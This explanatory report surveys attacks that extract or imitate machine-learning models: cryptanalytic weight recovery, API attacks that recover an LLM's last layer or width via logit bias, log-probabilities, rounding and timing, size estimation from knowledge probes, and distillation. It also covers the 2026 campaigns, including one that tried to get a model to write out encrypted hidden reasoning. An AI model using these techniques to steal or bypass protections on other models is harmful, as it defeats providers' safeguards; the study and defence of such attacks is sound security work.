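**Known architecture.** Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, find the size of each layer by trial. They guess one neuron, then two, and so on, running part of the attack each time. If the guess is too high, the weight lists recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each surplus neuron. With access to the network's raw outputs, they recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 8 to 14 million queries, depending on the method. They identified the architecture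 of every network they tested, so keeping the architecture secret may offer little protection if the attack's other assumptions hold.

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron looks at only a small patch of the image and many neurons share the same weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that an attacker can infer this structure from the recovered weights. For instance, the weights are zero outside the patch, so the attacker can tell how large it is. The method works with raw outputs or labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the label-only attack by several orders of magnitude by grouping the kinks more efficiently, and extends it to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

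The attacks need high numerical precision because they compare outputs for inputs that differ by very little. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, but a 16-bit number holds only about three, so rounding to 16 bits hides most of the differences between these outputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the existing polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

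These attacks need to query the network on arbitrary inputs. An image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values wouldn't allow the tiny steps they use. Rejecting inputs that don't look like photographs would also hinder the attacks, since they start from random noise.

### Why language models are different

A user of a language model sends tokens, and there are no intermediate inputs between "cat" and "dog". The attacker therefore can't move gradually towards a bend or measure the slope on either side.

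There may also be no bends to find, because many language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Their attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also use a smooth function, softmax. Carlini and colleagues call ReLU the only fundamental assumption of their attack, because any function that isn't made of straight pieces would prevent it. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) proposes measuring curvature instead, for one type of layer in a transformer, the design behind most language models.

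Theoretical results on attention are still a long way from a commercial model. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, from exact numerical outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this to several heads and to a simplified one-layer transformer with ReLU neurons. With H heads and d numbers per token, recovering the attention part takes

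2 × (4Hd² − 2H + 1)

queries, or about 17 million for 8 heads and 512 numbers. The attacker must also be able to replace all the input numbers with their negatives, which someone typing text can't do. A commercial model has many such layers stacked on top of each other. Its last layer is the main exception, because it is purely linear and an attacker can learn something about it from the logits.

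### What recovered weights reveal about the training data

An attacker can check recovered weights by using them to predict the target's outputs on new inputs, as in the two-feature example. If thousands of predictions match to many decimal places, chance isn't a plausible explanation. An attacker can't check a membership verdict this way, because no query returns whether the record was in the training data.

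But the weights don't usually identify any training record. Many different sets of patients could have produced the same three numbers in that example. The weights do give the attacker a private copy of the model, which they can use to compute the loss of any record without further queries. If the target returned only labels, the copy's confidence may be off by an unknown scale factor. Either way, the attacker still has to compare a low loss with the record's loss under models that never saw it.

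Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Reconstructing a recognisable face from one face-recognition model took about 20,600 queries per person, or around 800,000 for all 40 people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

For a few kinds of model, the parameters include training data. Kernel logistic regression classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so solving for its parameters means solving for those examples. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model with 20 stored images of handwritten digits and recovered recognisable versions of them. They also attacked a model that stored 1,257 images, assuming it stored only 10, and got blurred digits that resembled the average of each class.

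## What can queries reveal about the weights and size of a large language model?

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two commercial OpenAI language models through the API, at a cost of $4 for one and $12 for the other. This layer turns the hidden state into logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently described a very similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Providers then restricted the API fields that the attack relies on. Attacks that need fewer fields mostly give rough estimates of a model's size, and one of them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

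### Counting independent replies

Call the hidden state s, a list of h numbers, and the last layer W, a table with one row of h numbers for each token. The logits are

z = W × s

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds the results. Here is a toy model with five tokens and h = 2, and its replies to three prompts:

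| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, s = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, s = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, s = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

An attacker sees the logits but not W or the hidden states. Each reply has five numbers, but the third reply is twice the first plus the second. Any further reply will be a weighted sum of the first two, because only two numbers in the hidden state can vary. The attacker therefore collects replies until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent replies is h, the width of the model.

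Real replies contain rounding errors, so none is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the replies vary and measures the variation along each. The variation drops sharply after the h-th direction, where h is the model's width. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

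### From the width to the weights

The replies also contain W multiplied by another matrix. With the first two replies side by side as columns, token A has the row (1, 3), B has (2, 1), C has (3, 4), D has (0, 5) and E has (5, 0). This table equals W × G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know the hidden states, so they can't undo the multiplication.

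These replies fit W × G as well as they fit W, because a model with W × G as its last layer would give the same logits if its earlier layers produced G⁻¹ × s instead of s. The attacker therefore recovers W only up to an unknown h × h change of basis. This change preserves linear relationships between the tokens' rows, so in both tables the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B.

Even in this form, the layer reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker sends a new prompt and reads only the logits of A and B, which are 5 and 5. The only mixture that fits is twice the first reply plus the second, so the other three logits must be 10, 5 and 10. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this shortcut reduces the API calls needed for one full set of logits from 20,000 to about 800.

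### Getting the missing logits

The attack needs logits for thousands of tokens per prompt, but APIs return scores for a few at most. The attacker can get the others by using a logit bias to lift more tokens into the returned list. If the API returns log-probabilities for the top five tokens, the attacker can measure four new tokens per query and keep the fifth place for a reference token.

If the API returns only the top token's log-probability, and allows no bias except −1, the attacker can still estimate other tokens' probabilities indirectly. Suppose the top token has a probability of 50% and another token has 10%. A bias of −1 on the second token divides its share by e, about 2.72, before softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to 100%. The top token's probability rises to 53.4%, and the attacker can calculate the 10% from that rise. The estimates are imprecise because an unlikely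 token barely changes the top token's probability.

When no log-probabilities are available, the attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes a token the output. If a token's logit is 6.3 below the top one, a bias of 6 leaves the output unchanged and a bias of 7 changes it, so the gap is between 6 and 7. Repeatedly halving the range takes about 10 queries per logit. Testing many tokens in each query reduces this to 3.7 queries per logit.

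| Fields returned, in addition to a logit bias setting | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Top-1 log-probability, with bias limited to 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6 bits |
| Text only | 3.7 | 18 bits |

To find only the width, h, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each of slightly more than h prompts. For a width of 4,096, that takes about 4.2 million queries at 0.25 queries per logit. Recovering the whole layer requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 it takes about 100 million queries.

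A membership test needs far fewer queries, because it uses only the probability of the true next token at each position. If the API returns top-5 log-probabilities and accepts a logit bias, two queries per position are enough, one without the bias and one with it. A 32-token passage would take at most 64 queries, compared with hundreds or thousands for tests that estimate probabilities from sampled text.

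### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five models available on 1 January 2024. They further reduced the number of queries by using the logit bias to make the model repeat one chosen token, so that each request returned log-probabilities at several positions.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
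| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage. After they aligned the bases, the typical error in a weight was less than 0.001, while the error for a randomly initialised matrix would be about 0.02.

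Finlayson and colleagues attacked another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and did publish an estimate of its width. They collected nearly 6,000 replies and saw the variation drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty replies can only make the count too high. The guess is plausible, but it relies more on convention than on the measurement.

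OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The prices in the table are therefore historical, and the same queries may not work on a current model.

### How much of the model is one layer?

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%.

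Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers aren't linear. Khilar argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) that much of those layers may be impossible to recover from replies. Khilar built a toy network whose hidden state had 64 numbers, but whose inputs varied in only eight directions. In the layer before the last, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix acted only on directions that no input used, so Khilar could change them without changing any output. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also left every output the same, so the replies couldn't determine how many neurons the layer had. Inputs to a real model probably vary in many more directions, so the share of weights that can't be recovered could be much smaller, but the same obstacle applies wherever the inputs leave part of a layer unused.

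The recovered layer also contains no direct information about any training record. Training on any passage can change a token's row, whether or not the passage contains that token, so nobody can trace a row back to one document. An attacker with a complete copy of the model could compute a passage's loss, but the last layer alone isn't enough, because the loss depends on the hidden state, which only the missing layers can produce.

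### The ellipse in a model's outputs

Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The possible hidden states then lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. If the toy model had this step, its hidden states would lie on a circle, and its logits on an ellipse within the plane that contains all its replies.

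An attacker who found this ellipse would know more about W, because the unknown G could only be a rotation (or a mirror image) rather than any invertible h × h matrix. That leaves about half as many unknown numbers. Logits can't determine the rest because, as Khilar explains, rotating every hidden state and turning W the opposite way doesn't change any of the logits.

The difficulty is the number of replies required. An ellipse in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 coefficients, so the attacker needs at least that many points to determine it. For h = 2 that is five, but for h = 4,096 it is 8,394,752. Each point also takes many queries, because the attacker has to find about h logits for it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated the cost of collecting the points at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

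| Model | Width | Replies needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The calculation is an even bigger obstacle than the price. The attacker has to solve about h²/2 equations in as many unknowns. With the methods Finlayson and colleagues used, this takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Storing the equations for a width of 4,096 would take about 560 terabytes at eight bytes per number. They timed the calculation on 64 processors for widths of up to 256 and extrapolated to estimate that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They recovered the ellipse of a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. They can't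 rule out a faster method, but the ones they tried either ran out of memory or gave badly wrong answers.

Anyone who already has the last layer's weights can easily check whether a full set of log-probabilities lies on the ellipse. In tests on four open models, outputs lay far closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other. The researchers therefore propose using the ellipse as a signature, which a trusted third party could hold and use to settle a dispute over whether a certain model produced an output.

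### Rounding errors reveal absolute logits

Log-probabilities give only the differences between logits, so even a complete list of them leaves an additive constant unknown. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found a way to recover this constant from text alone when the API allows a logit bias, by exploiting how computers round numbers.

Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. Below 100 it can store steps of 0.1, but above 100 only whole numbers. Consider two models that give the same probabilities to two tokens:

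| | Logits | After adding biases of 1 and 2.4 | After rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 89 and 88 | 90 and 90.4 | 90.0 and 90.4 | second token |
| Model 2 | 99 and 98 | 100 and 100.4 | 100 and 100 | a tie, which goes to the first token |

With exact arithmetic, both models would choose the second token. Rounding makes them choose differently, which shows the attacker whether the logits are near 90 or near 100. In practice, 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven significant digits, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. The attacker can narrow down the logits' exact values by choosing biases that push the logits across a power of two.

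Chen and Gong prove that an attacker can recover two absolute logits with at most 52 queries. The proof assumes that the logits stay the same from query to query, that the model always picks the highest-scoring token and that the attacker knows the rough range of the logits. In practice the attacker may have to search for that range. They tested the attack on their own servers, using three common programs for running language models, and recovered the logits exactly for all 128 prompts on each, with about 118 queries per prompt on average. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and they didn't test a commercial service.

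By combining these absolute logits with relative ones, they also recovered the complete last layer of a tiny story-writing model, up to a change of basis. The model had a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, and the attack used about 14,300 generated tokens per prompt. The extra constant in the absolute logits doesn't affect any probability, so knowing it wouldn't improve a membership test. A provider can remove the leak by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias.

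### With one log-probability per token

The attacks described so far all use a logit bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced one that doesn't, called NightVision, in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. It assumes that the API returns the log-probability of each token the model generates and nothing about the alternatives. It also measures response time.

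The attacker can't choose which token's log-probability to see, but can send the same prompt repeatedly and record each token returned with its log-probability. To get more varied tokens, NightVision raises the temperature to 2 and uses prompts such as strings of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, for which the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. After enough samples, many tokens will have appeared at least once for most of the prompts. The attacker keeps a set of prompts and tokens for which every log-probability is known, and counts the independent replies as before. This set must contain more than h tokens, and collecting them takes most of the budget.

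Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, possibly because the attack needed more samples for those models. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for example, the replies collected within the budget didn't yet vary in all 4,096 directions.

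The attack used more than 200 billion tokens for each model with billions of parameters. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost at least $200,000. Each request used about 40 tokens, so the attack would need about 5 billion requests. Niu and colleagues' membership tests on Gemini-2.5-Flash cost about 33 cents per thousand requests, and at that rate the attack would cost $1.6 million. This estimate is probably too high, since most of their prompts were longer than the attack's. At 1,000 requests per second, the attack would take 58 days. By comparison, Carlini and colleagues found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200 when the API still offered the fields they needed.

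NightVision estimates the number of layers from the time the model takes to return its first token. For long prompts, this time is roughly

time = α + β × L × n² × h

where L is the number of layers and n is the length of the prompt in tokens. The attacker finds the constants α and β by timing open models whose dimensions are public, then times the target and solves for L. Only about 10 million tokens go to this part of the attack.

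The width and the number of layers then give an estimate of the total size. For a model built like Llama 3, with a vocabulary of V tokens, the formula is approximately

parameters = 2 × V × h + 13 × L × h²

With V = 128,256, h = 4,096 and L = 32, the result is 8.0 billion, which matches the smallest Llama 3 model. On models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were each off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true width. A real attack could do worse, because the researchers measured timing on their own servers, whereas a commercial service may run on unknown hardware and process many customers' requests together, which would change the timing.

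### Estimating size from what a model knows

A model's text answers alone can give a rough idea of its size, because larger models usually remember more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses about 1,300 questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a certain computer scientist works on. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so to answer correctly it must have stored them in its weights.

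Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Although newer models were much better at reasoning, they answered hardly more questions correctly than older models of the same size, so a curve fitted to past models should still apply to current ones. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number in use.

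Li estimates the size of a closed model by finding its score on this curve. The uncertainty is large, because a difference of 8 points in the score changes the estimate by a factor of 3.2. Li's 90% intervals extend by the same factor in each direction. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Only two of the open model sizes used for the curve were above 1 trillion, so the real uncertainty for the largest models is greater than these intervals suggest.

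The estimates also depend on how willing a model is to answer. The method puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters without extended reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to the newer model refusing more questions, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. An outside check of an earlier version of the study found that its estimates also changed a lot with the penalty for wrong answers. Li then dropped the penalty, but reports that other reasonable penalties would still shift some companies' estimates by a factor of two or three.

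Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests memory for famous texts instead. The method uses 123,000 prompts per model to check whether it can supply the next word after short fragments of 37 works that almost every large model has trained on, such as *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 open models that use all their weights for every token. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, the curve predicted its size to within a factor of two.

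For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić gives only lower bounds on size. These held for all 16 open models tested, but some were very loose. One model with 1 trillion parameters got a bound of 111 billion, while the bound for another was 86% of its true size. Nikolić also gives only lower bounds for closed models, because outsiders don't know whether they are mixture-of-experts models.

Both methods have been applied to several of the same commercial models:

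| Model | Li's estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's estimate if the model uses all its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion | 122 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion | 866 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (0.2–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion | 563 billion |

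Li's figures for the two Claude models come from versions with extended reasoning, which Nikolić switched off. None of Li's estimates falls below Nikolić's bounds, but Li's method ranks GPT-4.1 as the largest of the four models and Nikolić's ranks it as the smallest. Training may explain some of the disagreement. For instance, training a model not to recite books would lower its score on Nikolić's test without making it smaller.

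The estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo are even further apart. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that a model with a width of 4,096 usually has about 7 billion parameters in use. Nikolić's estimate is 17 billion, with a lower bound of 9 billion, and the model's score of 62.2% on Li's questions corresponds to about 250 billion. All three could be roughly right if GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture-of-experts model that uses a small part of its weights for each token, but these replies can't show whether it is.

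## How does imitating a model differ from recovering it?

An imitator collects the target model's replies and trains another model to give similar ones. The target is called the *teacher* and the new model the *student*. The imitator doesn't need the teacher's weights, size or training records. The student can do the same job with entirely different weights, so success has to be measured by its answers.

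### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Suppose a target model and two copies each sort ten photographs into cats (C) and dogs (D):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct | Same as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | | |
| Target | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | C | D | C | 6 | |
| Copy A | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | D | 9 | 5 |
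| Copy B | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | C | D | C | 6 | 10 |

Copy A is more accurate than the target, at 90% against 60%, but its fidelity is only 50% because it corrects all four of the target's mistakes and makes one of its own. Copy B has a fidelity of 100%, so its accuracy is also 60%.

Someone who wants a free classifier would prefer copy A, while copy B is more useful for rehearsing an attack on the target. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a membership test run on a copy works better if the copy closely reproduces the target's confidence.

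*Functional equivalence* is stricter than either measure. It requires the same output on every possible input, and copy B might still differ from the target on an eleventh photograph. Matching answers on a sample of inputs can't rule out such differences. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network with only nine hidden neurons can return zero for all but about one in 17 million combinations of three pixel values, so a copy that always returned zero would pass almost any random check. Attackers who recover a whole network's weights aim for functional equivalence, while imitators usually settle for accuracy or fidelity.

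### From queries to a student

Zhao and colleagues divide the imitation of a language model into generating queries, collecting the replies and training the student. With a final check added, the procedure is:

1. Choose inputs that resemble the task, such as photographs, programming problems or customers' questions.
2. Send them to the target and save each input with its reply.
3. Train the student to reproduce the replies, usually starting from an existing model.
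4. Send both models inputs that the student hasn't trained on, and count how often they agree.

Step 3 is ordinary training with the target's replies in place of the correct answers. If a classifier returns a probability pₖ for each class and the student gives qₖ, the loss for one input is

loss = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

The student's training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the target's. Suppose the target returns 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "dog" for an image. The student learns that the animal looks somewhat like a lynx. If the target returned only the label "cat", the student would train towards a probability of 1 for "cat" and learn nothing about the alternatives.

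If the target is a language model that returns only text, the student learns to assign high probability to each token of the target's reply. Each token is only one sample from the target's probabilities, but a 500-token reply provides 500 training examples, so text alone is enough for imitation.

### What do probabilities and better queries save?

Jagielski and colleagues measured the value of returned probabilities on a classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The imitator had none of those. They had photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and asked the target to label them. The table shows the student's fidelity, measured over the five likeliest classes:

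| What the student trained on | 130,000 photographs | 1.3 million photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels, with no queries | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| The target's five highest probabilities | 86.7% | 95.9% |
| All 1,000 of the target's probabilities | 86.4% | 96.2% |

The five highest probabilities were about as useful as all 1,000. Both improved on ImageNet's labels by only one or two points. Part of that gain may have come from learning how the target classifies images, which its labels alone would also have shown.

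An imitator can save far more queries by using unlabelled data well. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues also trained the imitator on photographs the target hadn't labelled, using guessed labels. With 250 queries, it reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training with 4,000 queries. On photographs of house numbers, the corresponding figures were 95.8% and 94.3%. However, the imitator already had all the target's training photographs and lacked only their labels, which is an unusually strong starting position.

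*Active learning* reduces the number of queries in a different way, by choosing each one based on earlier replies. Suppose a model approves every loan application above some unknown income between $0 and $1,024,000. An imitator who always queries the middle of the remaining range can locate the threshold to within $1,000 in ten queries. An imitator who queried random incomes would need about 2,000 queries to narrow the range that far on average. Most models have no single threshold, so the reduction is usually much smaller.

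*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that grade other models' answers. The method favours queries that differ from earlier ones, that the student is unsure about, or that might expose a bias in the target's judgments. It collects only scores and derives comparisons and rankings from them, so scores for ten answers to the same question give 45 pairwise comparisons without any more queries. These derived comparisons agreed with the target's direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average.

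Sun and colleagues trained student models to imitate how targets including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade answers, using only the text returned by about 300 or 2,000 queries. At best, the students chose the same answer as the target in 87.0% of comparisons between two answers and gave the same score in 73.3% of cases. Imitating a narrow skill such as grading can therefore take only a few thousand queries, whereas AI companies have alleged campaigns that used millions.

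### Style, ability and reasoning traces

Early attempts to imitate a general-purpose chatbot looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and skill, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, unless the training data covered the task heavily.

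A few thousand replies are enough to show how a chatbot organises an answer and how confident it sounds, but they contain only a small part of the information it can provide. The raters could easily see the style, but wouldn't always notice a wrong date or a faulty calculation. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a more capable model helped more than collecting more replies.

Reasoning models give a student model more to learn from than earlier models did, because they write out intermediate steps before answering. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "17", a student trained only on the answer has to find the method itself. A reasoning trace may give it hundreds of tokens of worked steps, many of which apply to other problems.

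DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly R1's reasoning traces. A student with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it without R1's traces, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This was a sanctioned use of DeepSeek's own model, with access to the full traces. Commercial providers usually hide their models' traces and show at most a summary.

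OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much a student model gains from a teacher's hidden reasoning. Researchers trained two students from the same pretrained model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what a customer would normally see, which was final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better after this first stage. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and with less computation the other student did better. Exact reasoning therefore helps, but a student can learn a good deal from visible replies, and later training can make up for some of what is missing.

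### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies. The prompts focused on programming, tool use and reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts were requests to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training another model.

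Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Google had found a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work.

The numbers later became much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five:

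| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

These totals depend on the period covered and on which traffic Anthropic has linked to each company. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic had put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

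Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, showed customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the replies for training.

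OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes a smaller campaign to obtain hidden reasoning, which began in the first week of July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and tried to get a model in another to write it out as plain text.

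OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all the activity was connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. We therefore can't tell from the number of prompts how much reasoning the operators obtained.

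### Denials and criticism

Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge at that point. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique.

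Others accused the American companies of a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that commentators responded sceptically to the February report and brought up Anthropic's own disputes over training data. In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, and got no answer before publication. This criticism matters for judging the companies' complaint, but doesn't make the alleged queries less likely to have happened.

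A more direct objection, raised by CyberScoop, is that OpenAI's post contains no technical evidence for blaming people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI told the publication it was withholding further details for security reasons. Anthropic gave more detail, saying it used internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Outsiders still can't check these matches without the underlying logs.

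### What can the logs establish?

A provider's logs are good evidence of what an account asked and what the model returned, but it is harder to work out who was behind the account. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts in a pool that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributed all of a pool's traffic to one company could therefore blame that company for another's queries.

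The logs may sometimes also contain evidence that someone trained a model on the replies. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic also had timing evidence against MiniMax. It detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer comparing rival products might also switch quickly, but would be unlikely to need the 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign.

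The company that trains on a model's replies may never have queried the model itself. Uren describes resellers that offer cheap access to American models in China and recover some of the cost by selling records of their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included purchased transcripts of this kind. In such a case, the provider would see thousands of apparently ordinary users and could not identify from its logs the company that later trained on the transcripts.

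### What could the student's own outputs show?

Some models describe themselves as another company's product. Zhao and colleagues mention this, along with similar patterns of response, among the signs of distillation. A model's claim to be another product is weak evidence on its own, because the model could have picked up the rival's name from the large amount of chatbot-written text now on the web.

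Resemblance to text that was never public is better evidence. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports on an August 2026 study that compared models' answers to 90 questions. The researchers gave models with downloadable weights the first few words of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For some prompts, Kimi K3 continued the text in strikingly similar ways. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, didn't resemble Claude in this way.

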